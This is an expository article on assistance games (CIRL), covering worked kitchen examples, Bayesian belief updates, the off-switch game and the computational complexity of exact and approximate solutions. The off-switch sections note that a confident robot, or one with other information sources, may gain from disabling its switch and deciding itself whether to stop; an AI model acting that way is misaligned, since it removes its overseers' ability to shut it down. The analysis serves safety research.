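# Solving assistance games: computational complexity and the costs of approximation

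## Assistance games and what their exact solution promises

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and a machine working on the same task. Both are rewarded according to the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those preferences are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form and called it CIRL, though later work mostly uses "assistance game". The paper starts from the difficulty of writing objectives down. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot's best plan is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Having the robot infer the human's reward and adopt it as its own also fails, because a robot that watches people get coffee in the morning would learn to get coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot instead has one permanent objective, to maximise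 the human's reward, and is uncertain what that reward is.

Safety researchers became interested in assistance games because of how an optimal robot behaves in them. A robot that solves the game exactly will ask questions when the answers are worth having, and under certain conditions it will let the human switch it off. These behaviours come from calculating expected reward, not from rules written by a designer, so they depend on the robot carrying out that calculation. In most sizeable games, doing so exactly requires far too much computation.

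### One kitchen, two meals

Suppose a human and a robot are about to make either soup or salad. The human knows which, but the robot knows only the probabilities, 0.6 for soup and 0.4 for salad. The human makes one move, the robot watches it and makes one move, and both receive the same reward, the sum of the entries for their two moves.

| Move | Reward if the meal is soup | Reward if the meal is salad |
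|---|---|---|
| Human chops the onion | +2 | +2 |
| Human fetches the stock | +1 | −1 |
| Human washes the lettuce | −1 | +1 |
| Robot heats the soup pot | +3 | −3 |
| Robot makes the dressing | −3 | +3 |
| Robot waits | 0 | 0 |

Both meals need an onion, so chopping it is always the most useful thing the human can do herself. The robot can do more good or more harm than she can.

The general definition has the same ingredients. There is a set S of states (what stands on the counter, what is in the pot) and a rule T that gives the odds of each next state after each pair of moves. The human has one set of actions and the robot another. A set Θ holds the possible reward parameters θ, here soup and salad, and a shared reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) turns a state, the two actions and θ into a number. A prior P₀, which both players know, gives the probability of each starting state and each θ.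 A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that picks a player's actions from what that player has seen, and a pair of policies earns

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of the shared rewards. In the 2016 definition the players move at the same time and then see each other's moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, let the human move first, as in the kitchen.

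### Belief

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over θ given what it has seen. After each human action, the robot updates this belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that the human would have acted that way if θ were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the human either washes the lettuce or chops the onion. She washes the lettuce 80% of the time if she wants salad, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if she wants soup. The robot starts with a belief of 0.40 in salad and 0.60 in soup. If it sees her wash the lettuce, salad gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and soup gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the belief in salad rises to 0.32/0.38, about 0.84. If she chops the onion instead, it falls to about 0.13.

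If the human always starts with the onion, whatever the meal, the robot learns nothing from seeing her chop it, and its belief that she wants salad stays at 0.40. If she chops it only when she wants soup, the robot learns that she wants soup. What an action reveals therefore depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with a different goal, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac single out as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The robot's assumption about that policy is its human model, and a wrong model can make it confidently wrong about θ.

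### Planning against a fixed human

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of planning one step after another, an agent sees the state, acts, collects a reward and moves to a new state whose odds depend only on the present state and the action. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, hides part of the state. The agent gets observations instead, keeps a belief, and plans over beliefs. The value of a belief b satisfies

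V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a, o is an observation that may follow, and b′ is the belief after that observation. The second term is where information earns its keep. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to beliefs from which the agent can choose well.

If the human's policy is fixed, the robot's half of an assistance game becomes a single-agent POMDP. The human is part of the environment, θ is part of the hidden state, and her actions are observations. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this problem the assistance POMDP in *AssistanceZero* and credit the equivalence to earlier work by Shah and colleagues. The robot policy with the highest expected reward in this POMDP is the best response to that human.

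A human who cooks as if she were alone always chops the onion, so the robot learns nothing from her action and still assigns probability 0.6 to soup. Heating the pot is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, making the dressing is worth −0.6, and waiting is worth 0. The robot's best response is to heat the pot, and together the two players expect 2 + 0.6 = 2.6.

### Planning as a pair

They could do much better if the human chopped the onion when she wants soup and washed the lettuce when she wants salad, and the robot heated the pot after an onion and made the dressing after lettuce. Soup would then earn 2 + 3 = 5 and salad 1 + 3 = 4, for an expected 4.6. No other pair of policies earns more, so this is the optimal policy pair.

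Checking each player separately would not have found it. When the robot heats the pot no matter what it sees and the human chops the onion every time, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player can improve on 2.6 by changing policy alone.

The human's half of the optimal pair also depends on what the robot believes. If the odds are swapped so that the robot thinks salad is more likely, the best convention is swapped too. The onion then means salad, and a human who wants soup fetches the stock. At even odds the two conventions tie at 4.5. If the human follows the first while the robot follows the second, her onion for soup gets her a dressing. Provided the robot still makes the dressing when it sees washed lettuce, the mismatched pair averages 1.5, less than the 2 they would get from an onion and an idle robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their paper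 on CIRL that the optimal pair is the best that two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and that finding it is a different problem from building a robot that works with a person who never agreed to a convention.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which the wrong convention leaves the human with no way to get what she wants. A human and a robot build one of two block shapes. From the current partial structure, placing a block to the side is the only efficient move for the first shape and one of two equally efficient moves for the second. A robot that models the human as an efficient solo builder therefore gives a side block probability 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second. Seeing her place one raises its belief in the first shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), for example from 0.25 to 0.4. At 0.4 the robot still favours the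 second shape and completes it, and the human's only other sensible move leads to the same result. A robot that expects her to choose her moves as signals interprets the side block as a clear request for the first shape, because she could have made the other move if she wanted the second.

### Why asking and teaching pay

The kitchen robot might also be able to ask which meal the human wants before it moves, with a penalty of 0.5 for the interruption. If she answers truthfully, asking yields 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, against 0.6 for heating the pot on a guess. The robot's reward depends on something it cannot see, so asking is worthwhile when the answer is expected to improve its next move by more than the penalty. Once it is more than about 92% sure of the meal, the expected improvement is smaller than 0.5 and it stops asking. The human likewise has a reason to teach, because her reward depends on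 what the robot does next. She will accept a slightly smaller reward on her own move to steer it, as she did by washing lettuce for +1 when an onion was worth +2. The shared reward creates both incentives, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that neither player has learning or teaching written into its objective.

In the paper's example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples makes 90 more, worth 45.9, while one that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The two choices have equal total value when 1 + 50 = 92(1 − θ), or θ = 41/92.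 By symmetry, she makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a solo expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the robot also had lower regret after demonstrations chosen to teach than after expert demonstrations. Regret is the reward it lost relative to a robot that knew θ.

In an assistance game, information is valuable only if it leads to more reward later, so a robot that only tries to reduce its uncertainty can do badly. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes cooking trials on a real robot, with one of the researchers playing the human. A method that maximised information gain fetched a tomato early, which few of the recipes required, and took eight extra steps. The proposed method began with steps common to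 most recipes, which led the human to take the steps that revealed their goal. These were proof-of-concept trials, too few to establish how large the advantage is.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour can appear without anyone deriving it mathematically. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites work by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed information seeking and question answering on their own. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. They argue that training for highly rated single replies discourages a system from asking what the user meant.

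### The off-switch game

The argument for deference is closely related to the argument for asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. They can still make the same choice after seeing the evidence, and sometimes they will make a better one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human's decision whether to use the off switch as this kind of evidence.

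Their game has one decision in it. The robot has some action in mind, whose value to the human is U. She knows U; the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot may act at once, bypassing her, which is worth E[U] by its own lights. It may switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it may propose the action and wait, and then she either lets it proceed or switches it off. Write π(U) for the probability that she lets it proceed. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's best unilateral choice:

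Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human lets the action proceed when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. The payoff from waiting is then U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0), and so

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative. Whatever value U takes, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the larger of E[U] and 0.

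Let U be +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has expected value 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0. Waiting has expected value 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, because the human blocks the action when U = −6. So Δ = 1.8, which is the expected loss she prevents, 0.3 × 6. In general, Δ is the expected loss her veto prevents if the robot would otherwise have acted, and the expected gain her approval allows if it would otherwise have switched itself off.

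The incentive to defer shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident that its action is good. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Stuart Russell's in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel. If the booking's value is uniform between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and proposing it is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, a Δ of 8. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5, so the assistant still defers, but Δ is only 0.5.

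### What the theorem assumes

The robot's incentive to wait depends largely on how well the human's decision tracks U. If she pressed the switch on a coin flip, waiting in the example above would be worth half of 1.0, and Δ would be −0.5. Her switching the robot off would then carry no information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a human between the toddler and a perfectly rational adult, the sign of Δ depends on how unsure the robot is and how error-prone she is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary robot beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

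Δ is strictly positive only if the robot's belief gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0. A robot that is certain of U gets Δ = 0 from a rational human and has no preference about the switch. If such a robot expects her to err at all, Δ is negative. A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because the same analysis shows that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value.

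The result also depends on the setting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original game assumes that both players receive the same payoff, asking is free, there is a single round, and the human knows everything the robot knows. In the second hotel booking, a penalty of just one unit for bothering the guest would remove the reason to ask her. Neth adds that the robot must maximise expected utility, be certain to update by Bayes' rule, and register the human's answer without error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that in their game the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

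### How hard an exact solution can be

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the length of the problem's description, and they usually state a planning problem as a yes-or-no question, such as whether some policy earns at least a given amount. P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows like some fixed power of that length. NP contains the questions whose yes answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. NEXP is defined like NP, except that the proof and the time to check it may be exponentially long. Each class includes the ones before it. P is provably smaller than NEXP, and most researchers believe it is also smaller than NP and PSPACE,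 though nobody has proved this. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out or make unlikely an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but the proofs typically construct instances that encode logical puzzles, and such instances may never arise in an ordinary kitchen.

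Finding the best joint policy for several cooperating agents, each with its own partial observations, is called a Dec-POMDP and is NEXP-complete. An assistance game is an easier kind of Dec-POMDP because only the human has private information, and that information never changes. This allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP, which is much easier to solve, but planning in a POMDP over a limited number of steps is still PSPACE-complete. Even the belief update can be hard. It took only two multiplications and a division in the kitchen example, but Neth cites a 1990 result by Cooper that updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard in general when the probabilities are given as a network of interdependent variables.

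Some assistance games in which the human teaches the robot are easy to solve. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class in which a single human action, read as a signal, reveals the goal completely. The robot can then plan as though its uncertainty will be gone after one step, an assumption that is usually too optimistic but is correct for this class. One round of best responses, starting from a human who acts as if alone, produces an optimal policy pair for the whole game.

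## Reducing the two-player game to a single-agent planning problem

An optimal policy pair for an assistance game must specify what each player does after everything that player might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in their paper on CIRL that a planner can compute such a pair by solving a POMDP, which has only one decision-maker. Without that result, the obvious approach would be to treat the game as a Dec-POMDP and use a general algorithm for that class, which can take doubly exponential time.

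### Why Dec-POMDPs are so hard

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that planning for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill an n-by-n grid under rules about which types may sit next to each other. Because n is written in binary, a short puzzle can describe a very large grid. Twenty digits are enough for a grid about a million squares wide.

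In the planning version, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its own square without knowing which square the other got. They lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same correct tiling, for instance if they got the same square and named different tiles. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they both follow the same complete, correct tiling, so finding perfect policies is as hard as solving the puzzle.

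This proof requires both agents to have private information, whereas in an assistance game only the human does. Assistance games are a kind of Dec-POMDP, so the theorem places them in NEXP when the number of steps is limited, but it does not show that they are NEXP-hard. Special cases of Dec-POMDPs can be far easier. For example, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the full state and each agent influences and observes only its own part of the world.

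### The coordinator

The reduction relies on a construction from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which introduces it with a small example. Two controllers each see two binary signals, one shared and one private, and then choose between two actions. Each controller can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of strategies to compare.

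Suppose a coordinator sees only the common signal and gives each controller a prescription, which is a table with one action for each value of that controller's private signal. Each controller has four possible tables, so there are 16 pairs for each value of the common signal. The coordinator can find the best pair for each value separately, so it compares only 32 pairs, and its choice is as good as the best of the 256.

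Nobody has to build this coordinator, because each controller knows everything the coordinator knows and can work out its own prescription. Nayyar and colleagues proved that every strategy for the controllers has a counterpart for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. When there are many steps, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the state of the world and the controllers' private information, the actions are prescriptions, and the observations are the information the controllers newly share.

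In an assistance game, both players see the state of the world and all past actions, so θ is the only private information. The human's prescription is a decision rule, a table that gives one action for each value of θ. The robot has no private information, so its prescription is a single action.

The human in the kitchen has three moves and two possible meals, which gives her 3² = 9 decision rules. The table below shows each rule's total reward if the probability of soup is 0.6 and the robot responds optimally to what it sees.

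| | Onion if salad | Stock if salad | Lettuce if salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Onion if soup** | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| **Stock if soup** | 4.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| **Lettuce if soup** | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

On the diagonal, she makes the same move for both meals, so the robot learns nothing. In every other entry, her move reveals the meal and the robot earns its full 3 points, so these entries differ only in the value of her own moves. The best rule is still the onion for soup and the lettuce for salad.

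Nayyar and colleagues call a pair of policies person-by-person optimal if neither player can improve it alone, as with the pair that earns 2.6. A planner that changes one policy at a time can get stuck at such a pair. The coordinator doesn't, because it evaluates each decision rule by the replies that the rule makes possible.

### A small hidden state and a sufficient belief

Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that the construction works for every assistance game, giving a POMDP with |S|·|Θ| hidden states in which a single planner can match the expected reward of any policy pair. A game with 100 world states and six goals therefore becomes a POMDP with 600 hidden states.

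In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include everything that each player has privately observed. A player who privately sees one of two signals at every step has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. The human in an assistance game makes only one private observation, at the start, and what they observe never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as an exponential decrease in complexity.

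The planner's belief update is also simple. If it has issued the decision rule δ and then sees the human take action aᴴ, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = aᴴ, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise.

It eliminates the goals for which the rule prescribes a different action and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The next state adds no further evidence, because the transition rule T does not depend on θ.

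Corollary 1 states that there is an optimal policy pair that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, except that the human's policy also depends on θ. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it summarizes everything in the history that is relevant to the decision, so the robot can discard the history once it has updated its belief. The human can track the robot's belief because she has seen everything the robot has seen. If the robot had sensors whose readings she could not see, those readings would also be private information and would have to be included in the hidden state.

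Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the corollary also justifies approximations that plan from the robot's belief alone, such as iterated best response, in which the players take turns improving their policies.

### 2,916 joint actions

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small, but it makes the set of actions much larger. At each step the planner chooses a decision rule for the human and an action for the robot, so it has

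|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|

joint actions to choose from. With three human actions, six values of θ and four robot actions, that is 3⁶ × 4 = 2,916, whereas a planner that chose only for the robot would have four. Each additional value of θ triples the number, and with 20 values there are about 14 billion joint actions.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of one such joint action, in which the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, while the robot prepares bread in either case. A two-step plan specifies a joint action for now and another for each observation that might follow, so if the observation is one of three human actions, the plan contains four choices. With four actions to choose from, there would be 4⁴ = 256 such plans, but with 2,916 joint actions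 there are 2,916⁴, or about 72 trillion. Exact algorithms discard many of these plans, but Malik and colleagues note that the algorithms' running time is still exponential in the number of actions, which limits this approach to very small games. They removed the exponential factor by computing the human's best action directly instead of searching through her decision rules.

### What general POMDP results imply

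Bernstein and colleagues credit Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) with the standard results that planning for one agent over a limited number of steps is P-complete when the agent sees the full state and PSPACE-complete in a POMDP. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) showed in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a policy within a fixed percentage of the best one for every POMDP. They stress that fast algorithms may still find good policies for many POMDPs without such a guarantee.

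Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that with no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that meets a given target. No algorithm can answer this question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The result holds with or without discounting.

Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards hardly count. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 100 steps changes the total by less than 0.0003. A planner can therefore stop after a finite number of steps and still get as close to the true value as required, though the finite problem may take far too long to solve. Whether some policy earns more than a given target remains undecidable. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues,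 2026) describes this gap between approximate and exact answers for a broader class of models that includes ordinary POMDPs. If some policy earns more than the target, a program can eventually confirm it by computing better and better approximations, but if none does, the program may run forever.

### How hard the joint problem is

Not all of these results carry over to assistance games, because the reduction turns every assistance game into a POMDP, and the resulting POMDPs might all be easy ones. Proving that assistance games are as hard as POMDPs would require turning every POMDP into an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that finding an optimal pair is "significantly easier" than solving a general Dec-POMDP, but they do not give a complexity class for it. For the joint problem, the results above establish only that games with a limited number of steps are in NEXP.

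The undecidability result does not apply to the joint problem when rewards are discounted and the sets of states, actions and goals are finite. The planner never needs to randomise, so each human action either eliminates a goal or leaves its probability unchanged relative to the other surviving goals. For a given starting state, the belief is therefore always the prior restricted to some non-empty subset of Θ. With six goals, for example, there are at most 63 possible beliefs. The joint problem is then a finite MDP whose states are pairs of a world state and a subset, and algorithms can solve it exactly, even when it never ends.

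This can still take a very long time, since the number of subsets roughly doubles with each goal added and passes a million at 20. The argument also requires the human to follow her decision rule without mistakes. If she sometimes errs, her actions only change how likely each goal is to be hers, and the belief can take infinitely many values.

PSPACE is also an upper bound for games whose number of steps is polynomial in the length of the game's description. A program can try decision rules one at a time and, for each rule, follow the possible courses of the game one at a time, keeping only the current rule and course in memory. This may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory.

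The problem's complexity also has a lower bound, even in a game with one round. Suppose the human can press any one of k buttons without penalty, and the robot then cooks one dish from a long menu. Each dish satisfies some of her possible goals, which are all equally likely. The two players do best by assigning one dish to each button so that the k dishes together satisfy as many goals as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find optimal pairs of policies in general, even if the human is perfectly rational and both players follow the plan.

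### The players have to agree beforehand

In the reduction, the coordinator gives the human a decision rule before she learns θ, and the robot uses that rule to interpret her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to programming both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", but they suggest that the solution could help train people to be better teachers. They do not address how the players should choose among several optimal pairs of policies.

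Suppose the robot in the kitchen follows its half of the optimal pair, but the human doesn't know the convention and always chops the onion. The robot concludes that she wants soup and heats the pot. It is wrong 40% of the time, and their average reward is 2.6 instead of 4.6.

Letting the robot ask a question at a penalty of 0.5 would not fix this, because the robot is already certain that she wants soup and expects to gain nothing from asking. A robot that knew she always starts with the onion would still think soup only 60% likely. It would ask, and they would average 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. The robot that fails to ask has solved the game exactly, but for a human who follows a different policy.

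The loss can be much larger than this. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs she is still learning. The pair can learn as well as possible if she uses her choices purely as a code for what she has observed, but the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes those choices differently than she encodes them.

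### Why expert demonstrations are not optimal

Many systems learn from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour. Their designers usually assume that the demonstrator acts as an expert would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to check whether such behaviour is the best demonstration. They split the game into a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone.

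In the deployment phase, the robot receives no more evidence about θ. They prove in Theorem 2 that it should then act as though θ were equal to the mean of its belief. In the earlier example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip worth θ or a staple worth 1 − θ, before the robot makes a large batch. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and she makes two staples exactly when it is below 1/3, a robot that sees two staples should act as though θ were 1/6. It makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 75, rather than 50 of each item, which would be worth 50 in total.

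If the human demonstrates as a solo expert, the robot's best response is to use IRL. But the human's best response to that robot is to make one of each item over a range of values around θ = 0.5, whereas a solo expert would do so only at 0.5. This example proves Theorem 3, that expert demonstration is not in general part of an optimal pair of policies.

In this example, the gain from teaching is small on average. When θ is close to 0.5, making one of each is worth up to 5 points more than the expert's choice. But θ falls in the range where teaching helps only about 11% of the time, so the average total over all values of θ rises only from 69 to about 69.3. The theorem shows that there are games where teaching helps, but it doesn't imply that the gain is large in most of them.

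Their navigation experiment tests a harder case. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid, and the robot then has to navigate alone from a random starting point. The reward of each location is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, such as closeness to certain points, and the weights are θ. Computing the human's exact best response would have been too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with the rule

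maximise φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here τ is the path she demonstrates and φ(τ) is the total of each feature along it. The first term is the reward of the path. The second penalizes the difference between φ(τ) and φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect on average if θ were true. The number η sets how much reward she gives up to communicate. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best location and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The teaching path visits both high-reward areas.

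Over the 500 random values of θ, teaching reduced the robot's regret, the error in its inferred rewards, and the difference between the paths implied by the inferred and the true rewards. The effect was consistent enough to be highly significant on each measure (F > 962, p < 0.0001), but these statistics do not show that it was large. Teaching improved the inferred rewards and the paths more with 3 features than with 10. The demonstrator was a program that knew how the robot learned, so the experiment does not show that people would teach this well.

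A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human often has no way to signal which reward she means, because many rewards have the same optimal path.

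## Helping a user with a hidden goal: worst-case hardness and a greedy rule

A designer cannot program the user, so in practice an assistant has to find its best response to whatever she does. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied this problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), two years before the CIRL paper appeared. Fern and Tadepalli had already proved most of the theorems in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010).

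Their model, the hidden-goal MDP, closely resembles the assistance POMDP. The user's policy is fixed but need not be good, and only her goal is hidden. She draws the goal at the start from a finite set G, such as a set of dishes to cook or folders to open. She and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant may pass when it has nothing useful to do.

If the assistant knew the user's goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. Since it doesn't, it faces one of |G| MDPs with the same states, without knowing which. *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2016) gives the same equivalence for any POMDP whose hidden variable stays constant. The assistant's problem looks much easier than a general POMDP, because the goal never changes and every user action is evidence about it.

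### Turning a formula into a user

Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether the assistant can earn a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for general POMDPs. This holds even if every action has a predictable effect, which is surprising at first because general POMDPs with deterministic dynamics are only NP-complete. However, the user's policy may be random, and her random choices can have the same effect as randomness in the environment.

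The proof translates a problem from logic into a game of assistance. Consider the formula

∀x₁ ∃x₂ [ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ].

The formula means that for every value of x₁, there is a value of x₂ such that at least one of the two is true and at least one is false. Each pair of round brackets contains a clause. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem when they may have many variables and alternate between "for every" and "there is".

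In the game, each clause is a possible goal. The user picks one at random and keeps it secret. The players then set the variables in order. The user sets each "for every" variable by flipping a fair coin, and the assistant chooses the value of each "there is" variable. The reward is 1 if the user's clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise.

With the formula above, the assistant should set x₂ to the opposite of x₁. Both clauses are then true, so it earns 1 whichever clause she picked. Now add a third clause, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). If x₁ comes up false, the first clause is true only if x₂ is true, and the third only if x₂ is false, so the assistant has to fail one of three equally likely goals. Since x₁ comes up false half the time, the best expected reward drops to 5/6. In general, the assistant can expect a reward of 1 only if it can respond to every sequence of coin flips in a way that makes all the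 clauses true, which is what it means for the formula to be true.

The state shows whether the user's clause is true yet, but this never helps the assistant. Once the clause is true, the reward is certain. Until then, her clause could be any of those still false, so the assistant must make them all true to guarantee the reward.

In this proof, the state transitions depend on the goal, which the definition of an assistance game does not allow. A small change fixes this. The user raises a flag when the latest values make her clause true, and the state records only the flag. Computing a best response in an assistance game is therefore PSPACE-hard too. When the user's policy is fixed, the planner does not have to search through her decision rules, but the problem is still as hard as solving a general POMDP in the worst case.

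### How much an informative user helps

Fern and colleagues call the games in this proof "quite pathological". The user in the proof flips coins, and her actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until the episode is over. A real user usually heads for her goal, so her first few steps narrow down what it could be.

Later work shows how much easier planning becomes when the evidence is better. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, study an agent placed in one of L hidden MDPs. They assume that in every state and for every action, any two of the MDPs differ by at least δ in the probability of some outcome. For an assistant, this would mean that any two goals always lead to noticeably different behaviour. After roughly log(L/ε)/δ² steps, the agent can then identify its MDP with an error probability of at most ε, so it needs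 a complicated plan only for that long. With S states and A actions, an algorithm can get within ε of the best reward in time

(SA)^(2δ⁻² log(L/ε)) × a polynomial.

The exponent grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, but it can still be large. With eight goals, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it is about 53. Chen and colleagues also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP. Their result does not apply directly to every assistant, because their model assumes the reward depends only on what the agent can see. The assumption also fails in many kitchens, because several recipes may start with an onion.

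Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that exact planning is still PSPACE-hard when every state has some chance of revealing itself completely. They use a formula game like the one above, but give the agent a 50% chance of seeing the true state at each step. After 20 steps, the chance that the agent has never seen it is below one in a million. The exact optimum still depends on what the agent should do in that case, although an approximate solution could ignore it.

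### Offers that the user can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli identified three problems with the general model. The user may act arbitrarily badly on her own, she may ignore useful help, and bad help may hurt her. They defined a narrower model, the helper-action MDP, that excludes all three.

For each action the user can take, the assistant has a matching action that offers help with it. In each state, the user's goal determines which actions she finds acceptable. If the assistant offers help with one of these, she takes that action and earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise, she chooses among her acceptable actions according to her own habits, and the offer has no effect on the reward or on what happens next. Opening doors ahead of someone walking through a building fits this description, because an open door she doesn't need doesn't hinder her.

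An assistant that knew the goal would earn the bonus at every step, so regret measured against that assistant is the number of offers the user rejects.

The restriction lowers the worst-case complexity only in some cases:

| User | Environment | What the assistant optimises | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of acceptable actions | Random | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
| At most a constant number k | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
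| One | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | Polynomial time |
| One | Random or deterministic | Expected reward | The greedy rule below is optimal |

The PSPACE-hardness proof reuses the formula game, with the environment flipping the coins. The user accepts every offer except possibly the last, which she accepts only if her secret clause is true. Even a careless assistant is therefore rejected at most once, but it is hard to compute whether the assistant can avoid that rejection.

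When the environment is deterministic and the number of acceptable actions is a constant k, a good policy is short enough to write down and check, so the problem is in NP. For any one goal, the game splits only when the user rejects an offer, and then into at most k branches. A good policy leads to at most log₂|G| rejections, so each goal has at most |G|^(log₂ k) possible endings. With eight goals and k = 2, each goal has at most eight endings. Minimising expected regret in this setting is also NP-hard, but Fern and Tadepalli only conjectured that it is in NP.

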